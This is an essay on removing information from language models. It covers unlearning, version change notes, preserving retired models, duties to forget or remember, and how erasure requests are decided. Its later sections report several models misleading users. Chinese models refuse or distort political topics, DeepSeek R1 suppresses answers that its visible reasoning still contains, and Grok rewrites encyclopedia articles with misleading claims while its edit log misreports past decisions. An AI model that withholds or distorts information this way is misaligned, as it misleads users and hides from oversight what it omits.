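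The better aim is a model whose answers include the paper's claims, its retraction and the reason for it. The reason matters because a paper retracted for plagiarism may contain valid information, as a researcher points out in The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. Developers could train each new model on the marked copy of a retracted paper instead of the original, and have their products check a retraction database before citing anything. The check would also catch papers retracted after training ends.

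The method suits false claims better than true ones. It would work well for the newspaper that printed a false accusation in 1996 and withdrew it a week later, but the reports of the treasurer's conviction were accurate, so there is nothing to retract. The rule for papers that breach someone's privacy comes closer to fitting the treasurer's case, because it removes the text but keeps a notice. But the title of a scientific paper seldom harms anyone, whereas a notice naming the treasurer would lead the neighbours to the court archive.

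### Answers without an origin

A retraction notice works because it is attached to a particular document, but a model's weights don't store documents separately. In *Memory Without Origin*, Lo (2026), who runs the University of Virginia's library, describes the consequence for archives. A chatbot trained on an archive's papers might correctly report that a community lost its land in 1887, and name the parties and the terms they broke. The reader still can't find out which archive holds the documents, who entrusted them to it or on what conditions.

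A developer can log which collections went into training, and Lo thinks it should. Tracing one answer through the weights to one document is much harder, and current methods produce only a statistical estimate. Under Lo's protocol for archives, the default is therefore not to let companies train general models on sensitive or donated collections. The protocol allows retrieval, because an archive can then see which item the system used, cite it and withdraw it later. Lo also warns archivists to read their digitisation contracts, since a company that scans a collection and keeps an unrestricted copy already has what it needs for training.

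A developer can undo the absorption of a collection by retraining without it, so Lo overstates the case in calling this impossible. But an archive usually can't make a developer retrain. The protocol also has a drawback for local history, because if careful archives refuse and careless websites don't, models will learn the history of small communities mainly from the websites. Retrieval would reduce this problem, provided the product actually searches the archive and its copy of the catalogue is up to date. Hammer suspects that static databases were one reason the specialised research tools did so badly.

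Gaps are also hard to see without a record of where information came from. When someone tears a page out of a minute book, the page numbers skip, a stub may remain in the binding, and the index may still list what was there. A model has no such markers, and it will write fluently about the town's finances even if it has lost information about the treasurer. The surest way to find the gap is to compare the answer with an outside source or an older version of the model, but this requires a researcher to already suspect that something is missing.

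Many removals together could mislead even a careful historian. Suppose that courts in one region convicted 60 mayors and 60 clerks of fraud. More of the mayors can afford lawyers, so 30 mayors get their convictions removed from a model, but only six clerks do. A historian who asks the model for a list gets 30 mayors and 54 clerks. The historian checks every name against the court files and finds no errors, because this check can find false entries but not missing ones. The historian could then wrongly conclude that clerks were convicted almost twice as often as mayors.

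### Version numbers and change notes

The easiest remedy is for developers to give a model a new version number whenever they change its weights, and for researchers to report that number. But Dong and colleagues found an exact version in only 14% of the mentions of closed models. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) points out that one name can cover several internal versions, with minor updates mentioned only in a changelog.

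Knowing a model's version number doesn't let researchers use it after it has been withdrawn. OpenAI also supplies a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when the model or its configuration does, but *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) notes that nobody can go back to the setup an earlier fingerprint identifies. Researchers may be unable to repeat an old experiment even if the model is still available. For example, the version of Anthropic's interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects the temperature setting, which researchers commonly use to make answers less random.

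Researchers can protect part of their work by saving the model's outputs. Of the 15 models named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), ten were gone by mid-July 2026, but the analysis survived because the project had kept 293 raw records. Dong and colleagues want every paper to state its plan for the model's retirement: saved outputs, results from a named open-weight substitute, or an admission that the work can't be repeated exactly. Others can use saved outputs to check the old analysis, but not to answer a new question.

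Removals call for something more specific, a public change note that gives the date, the versions before and after, the broad kind of information removed, the number of requests, the method and the measured effect on related facts. For example, a company might report that it used unlearning to remove 214 people's old criminal convictions in version 2.1, and that accuracy on related local events fell by four points. The political scientist could then repeat the January questions with that in mind, and the historian with the list of mayors would know to look for missing names. Chauvin and colleagues would go further and have companies disclose any systematic change that affects a model's output, including software changes.

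A change note describes a version of the model, so unlike a public register of erasures, it doesn't need an entry for each request. It can still help identify people whose information was removed. If both versions are available, anyone can ask them about the same thousand names and see which answers disappear, and a note that mentions one conviction in one county would narrow the search. Developers can reduce this risk by combining many removals in one update, as they would anyway under the periodic retraining that CNIL allows. Closing public access to the older version would reduce the risk much further, but it would also prevent researchers from comparing the two.

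### Keeping the unaltered model

The way to resolve that conflict is to keep the old model and control who can use it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a small and cheap first step. It did not promise access to the models, because the cost of running old models grows roughly in proportion to their number.

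Anthropic has gone further for one model. According to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model was formally retired on 5 January 2026 but stayed available to paying users of the chatbot, and to developers on request. Anthropic made no such promise for later models, and retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, and refers them to its sales team. A historian on a university salary is unlikely to be able to afford that.

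Anthropic can also keep its promise only as long as it exists, and the company could fail long before historians take an interest in its models. A national library could hold a second copy, along with the software needed to run it. Any library can already do this for open-weight models without asking permission. The untraceable copies of those models make erasure difficult for the treasurer, but they are also the safest archive for researchers.

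The treasurer can object that a preserved original still contains exactly what the developer agreed to erase. This is a serious legal objection. Under the GDPR, storing personal data counts as using them, and restricting access to a model makes extraction less likely but does not necessarily make the model anonymous. The developer would need a legal basis for keeping the original, and the archiving exception would protect a national library better than an AI company. Anthropic's commitment does not mention erasure requests.

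The objection is weaker as a matter of fairness. The treasurer asked for the chatbots to stop giving the neighbours the information, and the neighbours can't use a model kept in a vault, much as G.'s patients were unlikely to come across the unaltered original of Le Soir's article. Archives already hold far more sensitive material on these terms. The United States keeps individual census returns closed for 72 years and then opens them to everyone.

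Those terms would have to be strict. Researchers could question the old model on the library's computers, without downloading it, and the library could log their questions and refuse searches for private people's names unless a project needed them. The holder would also have to promise not to put the model back into general use. Anthropic hopes to make its past models publicly available again at some point, and if it had removed information from a later version by then, releasing the older model would make that information available again.

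Developers should remove some information even from the preserved copy of a model, such as the address of someone hiding from a violent former partner. They should attach a note stating what kind of information they removed. The copy would no longer exactly match the model that people used, and the removal might damage its knowledge of related facts, but researchers could still run most experiments.

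The treasurer's conviction, by contrast, is still recorded in the court file and the newspaper, so a historian of the town doesn't need the old model. Only researchers studying the model itself need it, and there are few enough of them for a library to check each application for access.

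## Whether there is a duty to forget or a duty to remember

A library could keep the unaltered model for researchers, but the treasurer's neighbours would still be using the current one, and somebody would have to decide what information about the treasurer it should provide. The law settles this only in part, because it leaves regulators and judges to weigh the treasurer's interests against the public's. Philosophers and legal scholars have tried to work out how much weight each deserves. Some argue that people have a duty to forget certain things about each other, and others that society has a duty to remember.

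### How remembering can wrong a person

Basu (2022), in *The Importance of Forgetting*, argues that people sometimes owe it to each other to forget. The first premise is that a belief can wrong someone even if the believer never acts on it. On this view, a mother who thinks her son wasted his education wrongs him even if she never says so, though saying so at a dinner party may hurt him more. The second premise, which comes from the philosopher Hilde Lindemann, is that a person's identity consists partly of the stories other people tell about them. The third is that everyone has a basic interest in shaping their own identity. People change, and anyone who clings to an old story about them makes the change harder, as parents do when they hold on to the future they imagined for a child before the child came out. Basu concludes that people have a duty to let go of stories that no longer fit.

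This duty rarely requires anyone to lose the information completely. A memory can fade until it takes effort to recall, which Basu calls archival forgetting. Someone can also keep a memory apart from the rest of their thinking ("siloing"), as a considerate doctor does when meeting a patient in a shop. The treasurer might be content with either. If the 1996 report existed only on paper in the town library, it would soon "function as forgotten", as Basu writes of the debt notices in *Google Spain*. Search engines stopped old records from being forgotten this way, partly because they show people things they weren't looking for. Someone searching only for Costeja González's email address would have come across his debts.

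One objection is that people can't forget on demand. Basu replies that they have some indirect control, since a memory often fades if they don't dwell on it, and that people in psychological experiments have managed to forget lists of words when told to.

The town's objection is more serious, because the residents whose taxes replaced the missing money have their own story, which includes the treasurer. If identities depend on shared stories, one person can't have sole control over this one. Basu accepts limits of this kind. In Elena Ferrante's novel *My Brilliant Friend*, Lila tries to destroy every trace of herself, and her friend Elena writes down her story anyway. Basu thinks Lila was asking for too much. The duty to forget is also only prima facie, meaning that weightier reasons can defeat it, such as the public's interest in misconduct that a whistleblower has revealed.

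The treasurer's case also falls outside the rule that Basu finally proposes, which covers what people learn through a violation of privacy, such as leaked nude photographs. A court convicted the treasurer in public, so the treasurer has to rely on the claim about change, and the strength of that claim depends on who is asking. A neighbour has little use for a thirty-year-old conviction, but a sports club that needs someone to manage its accounts has a better reason to ask, although old evidence is a weaker guide to what a person is like now.

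A chatbot has no opinion of the treasurer, so it can't commit the wrong that Basu describes. But it can make it harder for the neighbours to forget the conviction by bringing it up whenever someone types the treasurer's name. The argument therefore gives a developer good reason to stop the chatbot from volunteering the conviction, but much less reason to remove the conviction from the weights.

The case for forgetting is strongest for children. American juvenile courts were the first courts to destroy their records, so that children could start adult life afresh. Basu blames the later weakening of that protection on a racist panic over young "superpredators". OpenGlobalRights' *Remember me not* calls for a right to "algorithmic forgettability", especially for young people, and says its aim is the freedom to move on, not the erasure of history. Letting a fourteen-year-old shoplifter move on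 hardly conflicts with preserving history, because historians would lose almost nothing, but the conflict is much greater when the offender held public office.

### What people can ask of a machine

Nobody can make a friend forget an embarrassing evening, but a developer can train a new model without any account of it. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, build on that difference. They distinguish three modes of forgetting, which roughly match the methods described earlier:

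| Mode of forgetting | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never knowing, or forgetting exactly | Data filtering or retraining | Stability AI removed explicit images from the training data for version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion |
| Knowing, then forgetting imperfectly | Unlearning | The invented case of Dorian |
| Knowing but not saying | Suppression | GitHub added filters to stop its programming assistant, Copilot, from reproducing public code exactly |

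Several anonymous forum posts falsely accused Dorian of fraud. The posts never spread, and the forums later took them down, but a developer had already collected them as training data. Because Dorian's name is unusual, the model has learned to connect it with fraud, and it repeats the accusation even when someone asks about something else. The developer tries to make the model unlearn this connection while keeping the facts that Dorian is an entrepreneur and a skilled gardener. Aslam and colleagues think Dorian would expect complete removal, which current unlearning methods may not deliver.

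Dorian has an excellent case, but mainly because the allegations are false. Like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, Dorian is asking for more accurate answers. If a court had convicted Dorian of fraud thirty years ago, Dorian couldn't give that reason and would have to argue as the treasurer does.

The paper's argument for demanding more of machines does apply to a true past. It rests on the principle that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The friend has no duty to wipe a memory because no human can do it. Aslam and colleagues conclude that stronger forms of forgetting may be obligatory for machines, since a developer can be able to retrain a model. They answer the usual complaint that retraining costs too much by citing Stable Diffusion. Stability AI retrained it to remove explicit images but chose to leave in the work of artists who had also demanded removal, though it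 could have removed that work too.

Being able to retrain a model is not in itself a reason to do it, just as being able to pulp its newspapers gives a library no reason to pulp them. Aslam and colleagues would probably agree, since they take demands seriously only if they rest on rights or other moral claims. The treasurer would still need an argument like Basu's before retraining was worth considering. Stability AI also removed a whole category of images while preparing a new version, which costs far less per request than retraining for one person. And a model retrained without the three newspaper pages would lose anything else found only on them, perhaps the only report of a flood or a school closure.

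Aslam and colleagues also argue that suppression may not be enough, however well it works. They imagine a state that collects detailed information on where its citizens go and promises never to use it. The citizens can still complain, because the state should not have the information at all. The analogy suits medical records or a home address that a developer should never have collected, but it suits the treasurer's conviction less well, because the court announced it and the newspaper printed it.

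Chang takes the opposite view in *Superintelligent AI and the Right to Be Forgotten* for AI systems far more capable than people. Such a system could work out deleted facts from the information it still had, so Chang argues that the law should regulate what it does with information instead of what it holds. Chang overstates the difficulty of selective deletion from a neural network by calling it mathematically impossible, since retraining without a document removes its influence. But regulating how a system uses information fits the treasurer's complaint, which is about what the neighbours hear.

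Aslam and colleagues want developers to state which mode of forgetting they aim for and to justify not using a stronger one. That would help readers as well as people who request removals. The paper leaves open how to stop powerful people from using the same methods to cause "digital amnesia".

### Whether a model should remember everything

The most sweeping case for remembering comes from Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and Yampolskiy (2025), in *The Right to Be Remembered*. It runs roughly as follows:

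1. People increasingly rely on language models for information.
2. A model gives a single fluent answer, which hides whatever it leaves out.
3. People and events that models leave out will gradually disappear from collective memory.
4. Collective memory is a public good, because it preserves evidence of wrongdoing and lets later generations build on earlier work.
5. Models should therefore hold as complete and truthful a history as possible, and this collective interest must take precedence over individual claims to erasure.

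They compare removing data from a trained model to a lobotomy. They know that the GDPR has exceptions for free expression and historical research, but they think that society's interest in an undistorted history generally outweighs the privacy rules, which lawmakers wrote with commercial databases in mind.

They assert the first premise without measuring it, though the American survey described earlier gives it some support. Their evidence for the third premise concerns neglect. Only about 40% of 496,665 biomedical articles published between 1966 and 2015 had a DOI, the permanent identifier that helps people and programs find a paper. The figure was close to zero for articles from Russia, Ukraine and Thailand. By some estimates, half of all web addresses stop working within about a decade. These are good reasons to worry about people whose work leaves few traces online, but erasure requests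 did not cause either problem.

The fifth step doesn't follow from the other four, because the model was already incomplete before the treasurer's request. People have always relied on archives to learn about the past, and archives throw most documents away. Stainforth (2021) writes in *Collective memory or the right to be forgotten?*, "To remember, or select, is at once to forget". Developers also choose what to include. In *Memory Undone*, Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) describe exclusion as a normal part of working with data, because at every stage people choose what to collect, label or dismiss as noise.

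Zhavoronkov and colleagues partly concede this when they write that remembrance should mean keeping only meaningful human contributions, not all data. Someone then has to judge whether a town treasurer's fraud is meaningful enough to keep, and their override was supposed to make that kind of weighing unnecessary.

Even complete training data would not produce complete answers. According to their self-descriptions, models produce common material too often and rare material too seldom. A village midwife's diary could be in the training data of every large model without affecting a single answer. Putting the diary online and having chatbots search for it would do more to preserve her memory than refusing the treasurer's request.

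A narrower version of the argument is much better. Archivists usually select by a general policy, and they don't take instructions from the people the files embarrass. Erasure requests come from those people, and the ones with money and lawyers will make more of them, as in the earlier example of the mayors and the clerks. A blog post from IFLA, the international federation of library associations, reports the worry that the right to be forgotten can hide what people in power have done. So even someone who accepts that every memory is selective has a reason to be suspicious of selection on request.

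### Many voices, original sources and trust

*AI Governance as Regulation of Collective Memory* (Shur-Ofry, 2025) offers a standard that doesn't depend on completeness. Collective memory is what a group remembers together, including events that few of its members witnessed. For example, people born after the first moon landing still say they remember it. Collective memory needs accurate facts, but groups also draw different meanings from the same event. Shur-Ofry identifies three things that collective memory depends on and that AI may weaken.

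Collective memory needs many voices. When Shur-Ofry and colleagues asked models about prominent historical figures, the answers often named the same few people, such as Lincoln and Darwin, and varied much less than people's answers did. Combining the answers of several models added others, including Florence Nightingale and Marie Curie. Competition between models therefore helps, and so might publicly funded models trained on local-language material, though these would also give governments some influence over what people remember.

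Collective memory also needs original sources, such as letters, photographs and witness statements. The historian Saul Friedlander argued that the Holocaust was so extreme that people living in normal circumstances struggle to grasp that it really happened. These sources may help them grasp it when even an accurate summary does little.

The third requirement is trust. People trust museums, libraries and archives because these exist to serve the public. They may extend the same trust to an AI company's product, although nobody can be sure the company will put the public's interest in history ahead of its own interests. Shur-Ofry proposes that the law treat companies that pass on collective memory as "memory fiduciaries", whose duties would include integrity.

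By this standard, granting the treasurer's request does limited harm if only one company does so and says that it makes such removals. The harm is greater if every major developer grants it, because asking a second chatbot would no longer help, and greater still if they don't disclose the removals. But keeping the conviction in the weights wouldn't meet the standard either, because a chatbot that mentions the fraud without a source gives townspeople a single account with no documents and little reason to trust it.

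### When it matters that a model is not an archive

People who favour removal can reply that a model is not a record, so removing the criminal conviction from a chatbot destroys no history.

That reply is correct within limits, and it is strong when the sources remain easy to find. If every chatbot stopped mentioning a president's fraud conviction, people would still come across it in books, films and conversation.

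The reply fails for people who consult only the model. Suppose a resident asks whether anyone has ever stolen from the town, and the chatbot describes a burglary at the town hall in 2003. The court file on the treasurer may be intact, but the resident has no reason to look for it. Basu's point about the newspaper in the library, that a record can be effectively forgotten if nobody has reason to open it, applies here too.

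Removal helps the treasurer only because most people will look no further than the chatbot, so its defenders can't promise that it will make a real difference to the treasurer and none to the public. They would do better to argue that the benefit and the loss come from different questions. The treasurer mainly wants protection from people who type in a name, while the town needs an answer for people who ask about its money. A developer can instruct a chatbot to treat those questions differently, although a neighbour who guesses the right question will still get the name. The developer can't easily make the same distinction by removing the conviction from the weights.

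Sources can also become harder to find over time. IFLA reports that 70% of countries don't guarantee libraries, archives and museums the right to preserve works with the most suitable technology. *The Political Threats of Vanishing Culture* (Menna and Bailey, 2026), written from the perspective of the Internet Archive, warns that the move from selling physical copies to licensing digital ones endangers the work of these institutions. Removing information from a model may do no harm while a local newspaper's archive still has it online, but may do considerable harm once the newspaper has closed and its archive is gone.

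IFLA's version of a right to be remembered relies on libraries, archives and museums, not on AI models. The main duty to remember seems to belong with these institutions, because they can keep dated originals, which an AI company's model can't replace. An AI company has a smaller duty, but it grows as more people stop checking other sources.

### Victims, the dead and public officials

People who have suffered grave injustices have a much stronger claim to be remembered than the treasurer's victims, who were taxpayers who each lost a little. *Epistemic Reparations and the Right to Be Known* (Lackey 2022) begins with Lucas Baba Sikwepere, whom a police officer shot and blinded in apartheid South Africa. After testifying to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, he said it felt as if he had got his sight back. Jim Fogle spent 34 years in prison in Pennsylvania for a murder and rape before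 DNA evidence helped clear him. He was free by 2015 but still wanted people to know the truth about his case.

Lackey argues that such people have a right to be known, which others fulfil by listening to them. This goes further than the United Nations principles in Orentlicher (2005), *Updated Set of principles for the protection and promotion of human rights*, which include victims' right to know what happened and a duty to preserve memory. Under that duty, states must keep archives of human rights violations and guard against attempts to deny that the violations happened.

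A model can't fulfil the right to be known, because only a person can know someone in Lackey's sense. Having Fogle's story in a model's weights helps him only if people read it. But removals could still harm him. If a witness at his trial had the reports of his exoneration removed, a model might retain the older reports of his conviction, and its users might read that he was a murderer. Lackey adds that such wrongs pass to descendants, so the false story could also wrong Fogle's grandchildren.

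One survivor of abuse may want everyone to know her name, and another may want hers removed from every chatbot. A developer can respect both wishes about their own names, but neither survivor should decide alone whether people can learn about the abuser. Remembering is also not always safer for a society. *…And if there was also a duty to forget*, an essay in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, argues that people should try to remember where possible but that more forgetting is sometimes the only safe choice.

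*Political Forgetting* (Bryan, 2026) sets out when a society may choose to forget. One example is the Earl of Clarendon's appeal to the English in 1660 to forget the divisions of their civil war. Nobody could literally have forgotten the war, so Bryan understands political forgetting as an agreement to pay less attention to something. Such an agreement is justified only if it doesn't hide a continuing injustice, all the affected groups freely endorse it, and people remain entitled to raise the subject again. Clarendon's appeal probably failed the first condition, since it seems to have put opponents of the monarchy at an unfair disadvantage.

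Bryan is writing about whole societies, but the conditions are also useful for judging removals from a model. If a developer removes the name of a man who ran a prison camp, his former prisoners haven't agreed to it, and they may find it hard to reopen the subject with people who have never heard of him. A developer that only stops a chatbot from raising an old conviction unprompted comes closer to meeting the conditions, because people can still ask about it.

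Basu's main reason for forgetting is much weaker when applied to the dead, because they can no longer become someone else. Zhavoronkov and colleagues argue that privacy interests fade after death while the historical value of a life remains. They infer that developers should build the entire digital legacy of the dead into their models. That inference is too quick, because a dead person's messages also contain living people's secrets. A model trained on those messages might repeat the secrets right away, whereas an archive could keep the messages closed for fifty years.

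If the reasons for silence weaken when a person dies, reversible methods have an advantage. A developer can lift a filter on the treasurer's conviction after the treasurer's death, much as an archive opens a file on a set date. Restoring a fact removed from the model's weights is harder, and by then the developer may no longer have the source documents.

The duty to remember is strongest for the official acts of people in power. Bryan holds that the right to privacy covers people's personal lives and not their political actions. This is a firmer line than in *Hurbain*, where public standing was only one of seven criteria. The treasurer's theft from public funds was plainly an official matter, but that doesn't mean the treasurer has remained a public figure for thirty years. Residents can reasonably expect an answer when they ask who stole the money, but have a weaker claim to hear about the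 theft when they ask who won the prize for the best roses.

### Silence is different from falsehood

None of the arguments for forgetting justifies a chatbot saying that the theft never happened. The duty Basu describes is to let go of stories that no longer fit a person, which doesn't support telling a false one, such as that the treasurer retired honourably in 1996. A friend can introduce the treasurer at a party without mentioning the conviction, but if the friend tells the sports club that there was no conviction, the club may hand over its accounts because of a lie.

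Saying nothing about someone can also be wrong. Lackey distinguishes the wrong of making people invisible from the wrongs of vilifying or distorting them, and a chatbot can contribute to all three. But ignorance is easier to correct than a false belief. Someone who has heard nothing about Fogle can learn the truth, while someone who believes he is a murderer first has to discover that this is false, and may not want to.

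Zhavoronkov and colleagues distinguish accuracy from honesty. An answer is accurate if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches what the model says when asked neutrally and without pressure. If a developer hides the conviction by instructing the model to say that the treasurer retired, the answer is both inaccurate and dishonest. If the model has actually lost the information about the conviction and guesses that the treasurer retired, the answer is only inaccurate, but it misleads the sports club just as badly. Zhavoronkov and colleagues want models to decline to answer when they lack good evidence. Supporters of erasure can want this too, since declining also protects the treasurer.

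A chatbot can withhold information more or less openly. Basu mentions the legal scholar David Pozen's distinction between shallow secrets, where the public knows that someone is withholding something, and deep secrets, where it doesn't. Refusing to discuss the treasurer creates a shallow secret, while answering "I don't know" can create a deep one. Whichever name a user types, the chatbot could display a standing notice that it leaves out some old convictions of private people. This might satisfy both the treasurer and historians, because it would disclose the omissions without identifying the people they concern.

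Leaving something out can make an answer false if the answer looks complete. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot for a list of every local official convicted since 1990, and it names five of the six, omitting the treasurer. Every name is correct, but the list implies that there were only five. To leave out the treasurer without deceiving anyone, the chatbot would have to add that some names may be missing.

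## Who should authorise an erasure

Under the GDPR, the treasurer's request goes first to the company that runs the chatbot. The treasurer will explain what harm its answers do, but nobody will explain why a resident might one day want to know where the town's money went. The company also loses almost nothing if it drops one old conviction from its answers. The treasurer can complain to a regulator about a refusal, but residents won't complain about an erasure because they will probably never find out about it.

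Search engines have handled requests this way since 2014, and their record is the best guide to how AI companies would decide.

### How Google decides

After *Google Spain*, Google had to make the first decision on every delisting request it received. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure from inside the company. The requester fills in a form with the addresses of the pages, the searches that lead to them and a short comment. At least one reviewer then considers whether the request is valid, who is making it, what the page contains and who published it. Reviewers may ask the requester for more facts.

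The median decision took 85 days in the first two months, while reviewers were still working out what counted as irrelevant or excessive, but six days from January 2017 onward.

Whether Google delists a page depends heavily on who asks. Between January 2016 and May 2019, it delisted 77.2% of the pages requested by minors, 46.5% of those requested by private individuals, and 13.2% of those requested by current and former officials and politicians. One prominent former politician asked Google to delist a Wikipedia page about a conviction, arguing that it was spent (old enough that the law no longer held it against the person). Google refused, citing the politician's public role and the public's interest in the conviction. The treasurer would fall into the same category, though hardly anyone outside the town would know the name.

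Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* reports 1,728,375 requests up to 16 February 2025, covering 6,809,234 web addresses. Google had delisted 51.3% of the addresses it had decided on and kept the other 48.7%. Many refusals have causes other than the public interest, so the 48.7% doesn't show how often that interest prevailed. In the earlier data, 25.8% of requests filed after 2016 failed because of the requester's mistakes, such as giving an incomplete address.

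Requests made with professional help seem to succeed more often. The thousand most frequent requesters, mostly law firms and reputation managers, accounted for 16.3% of the addresses in the study but 23.4% of those that Google delisted. Their success rate was about 64%, compared with 41% for everyone else. This may be because the firms choose better cases. Still, the figures give some support to a historian who worries that wealthy people will edit the past more successfully than poor ones.

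Hearing only one side also makes it easier to deceive the reviewers. A businessman convicted of benefit fraud sent Google documents that appeared to show a court had acquitted him, and Google delisted 150 pages. He later asked it to delist reports of another conviction, for forging court documents about his acquittal. The reviewers re-examined the first documents, found they were forged and restored all 150 links. A developer that had removed the same conviction from a model's weights could not have reversed its mistake so easily.

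Google publishes totals, broad categories and a selection of cases without names. In one case, a person in Belgium who had taken part in important events in a South American country asked Google to delist four pages about those events, saying that the pages put their family at risk. Google refused because the events were historical. An outsider can follow that reasoning but can't check it, since Google doesn't identify the country or the pages. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that publishing more would expose the people who made the requests. That is a good reason not to publish the pages, but an independent auditor could still examine them in confidence.

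A page may disappear from search results even after Google refuses to delist it. One popular Italian news site used its robots.txt file to block search engines from about a fifth of the pages that people had asked Google to delist. Google had kept some of these pages in the public interest, but they vanished from the results of every search, including searches for the events they reported.

### What 32 regulators found

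Google has handled erasure requests for years, but most organisations have very little experience with them. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities across Europe examined how 764 controllers, including ministries, hospitals, shops and newspapers, respond to these requests. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) combines their findings. About 70% of the controllers received fewer than ten requests a year, and most had received none in the previous two years.

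Seventeen authorities found controllers that had no procedure for erasure requests, or had one that was incomplete or rarely reviewed. More than a dozen reported difficulties with the exceptions in Article 17. Some controllers applied an exception automatically without looking at the individual case. Some online newspapers and similar outlets cited free expression to refuse requests but had no record of weighing it against the person's rights. Some controllers couldn't say how many requests they had refused.

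The authorities that took enforcement action found the refusals justified overall, so these failings don't show that most refusals were wrong. But the authorities had approached 7,943 controllers, and some of those that didn't reply may have had no procedure or feared an investigation, so the actual situation could be worse.

For the historical record, the bigger gap is that the authorities weren't looking for excessive erasure. The report lists seven recurring problems, including poor training, unclear retention periods and incomplete deletion from back-ups, but not erasing too much. Regulators hear from people whose requests have failed, and they have little reason to look for articles that newspapers gave up too easily. The dissenting judges in *Hurbain* feared that newspapers would do this, and the survey doesn't show how often it happens.

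### Changes ordered by a state or an owner

Google's reviewers and the newspapers may decide badly, but unlike some governments, they have no particular wish to change history. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot that could influence public opinion.

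In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions on Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Wikipedia pages blocked in China and Human Rights Watch reports. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models had refusal rates of 10% (ChatGLM), 32% (Ernie Bot), about 36% (DeepSeek) and 60% (BaiChuan). The five American models' rates were between 0% and 2.8%.

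Some answers were worse than refusals. Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize while he was imprisoned in China for demanding political reform. One Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Technical weakness doesn't explain the refusals well, because the difference between the two groups was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, also dated from before the rules took effect. But decades of censorship have left gaps in the Chinese-language web that models learn from, and Pan and Xu don't claim to prove that the rules caused the difference.

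In DeepSeek's R1 model, at least part of the effect is suppression. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the 99 topics that R1 censored most and found that in nearly every case the reasoning contained more of the relevant terms than the answer did, so the information was still in the weights. On other questions R1 skipped the reasoning altogether, as in an example from *R1dacted* (2025) where it declined to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square.

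An overall refusal rate would not reveal any of this. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models on Wikipedia topics from July to September 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and DeepSeek, in English, 2.5%, but DeepSeek's refusals included the political persecution of intellectuals. An auditor therefore has to check which subjects are missing. Even then, one refusal proves little about motive, since a set-up imitating ChatGPT also refused the topic of suffering under communist rule in China.

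Restrictions like these may spread beyond the country that ordered them. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same requests for help with political activity, changing only the setting. Chinese-developed models, including open-weight ones, refused more often when the setting was China than when it was a foreign or fictional place. The requests were not about history, but if a restriction is in the weights, anyone who downloads the model gets the restriction too.

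A state can also influence foreign companies' models without asking the companies for anything. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, found that commercial models answered more favourably about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English, and linked this to state media in the training data. Reviewing erasure requests would not catch this kind of influence.

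The owner of an AI company can attempt something similar without legal backing. In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, announced that Grok would rewrite all human knowledge, adding what was missing and deleting errors, and that xAI would then retrain on the result. Fortune (2025) reports that in September he said Grok would classify what was true, partly true, false or missing on a page, and rewrite the page accordingly.

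Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, followed on 27 October 2025 and opened with about 885,000 articles. According to EDMO, a European observatory on disinformation, Musk had told xAI to have Grok go through the top million Wikipedia articles, add to or change them, and delete whatever was incorrect. The fact-checking site PolitiFact compared articles from the two encyclopedias and found that where Grokipedia's text differed, it lacked sources or introduced misleading or opinionated claims, and that Grok had often cut context. The New York Times' *Elon Musk challenges Wikipedia with his own AI encyclopedia* reports that Musk had also adjusted Grok to lean further to the right.

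Readers could suggest corrections to Grokipedia, but Grok decided on them. By February 2026 Grok was also making most of the suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), so it was deciding mostly on its own suggestions. DiResta and Robertson found no decisions after 24 April and 13,002 suggestions still waiting (*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, 2026). Before that date Grok had approved about three-quarters of factual corrections.

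The site's records had changed as well. After a mass rewrite in March, its log listed as rejected many suggestions that Grok had earlier accepted. On the page for the actress Prunella Scales, this happened to nine out of ten suggestions, though the article apparently still contained the changes. A public feed of edits had also disappeared. DiResta and Robertson first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, but the page of a second-division football club had stopped changing too. Neglect is therefore a more likely explanation than censorship, though that is no better for a person whose biography is false.

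Musk is free to publish an encyclopedia, and anyone can compare its articles with Wikipedia's. A model trained on the rewritten articles would be much harder to check, because readers couldn't see which facts Grok had altered.

### Five possible deciders

| Decider | Competence | Speed | Independence | Who speaks for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Understands the model, rarely the history | Days or weeks | Low; saying yes is cheaper | Nobody, unless the company volunteers |
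| Data protection authority | Strong on privacy, weaker on historical value | Months or years | Good where governments leave it alone | The authority itself, but people with privacy complaints bring it most cases |
| Court | Strong on evidence and competing rights | Years | Usually the best | A publisher or developer willing to pay for lawyers |
| Legislature | Suited to general rules, not single cases | Years | Accountable to voters, but its members may want their own pasts hidden | Anyone who takes part in the debate |
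| Panel with archivists | Strong on historical value; needs legal and technical advisers | Weeks, with enough staff | Depends on who appoints and pays it | An advocate with that job |

The differences in speed are large. Google's median was six days, while Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint about an invented murder was still pending after 20 months. G. first wrote to Le Soir in 2010 and got a final judgment in 2023. A person who is losing work because of a chatbot's answer can't wait that long, and by then the developer will have replaced the model several times.

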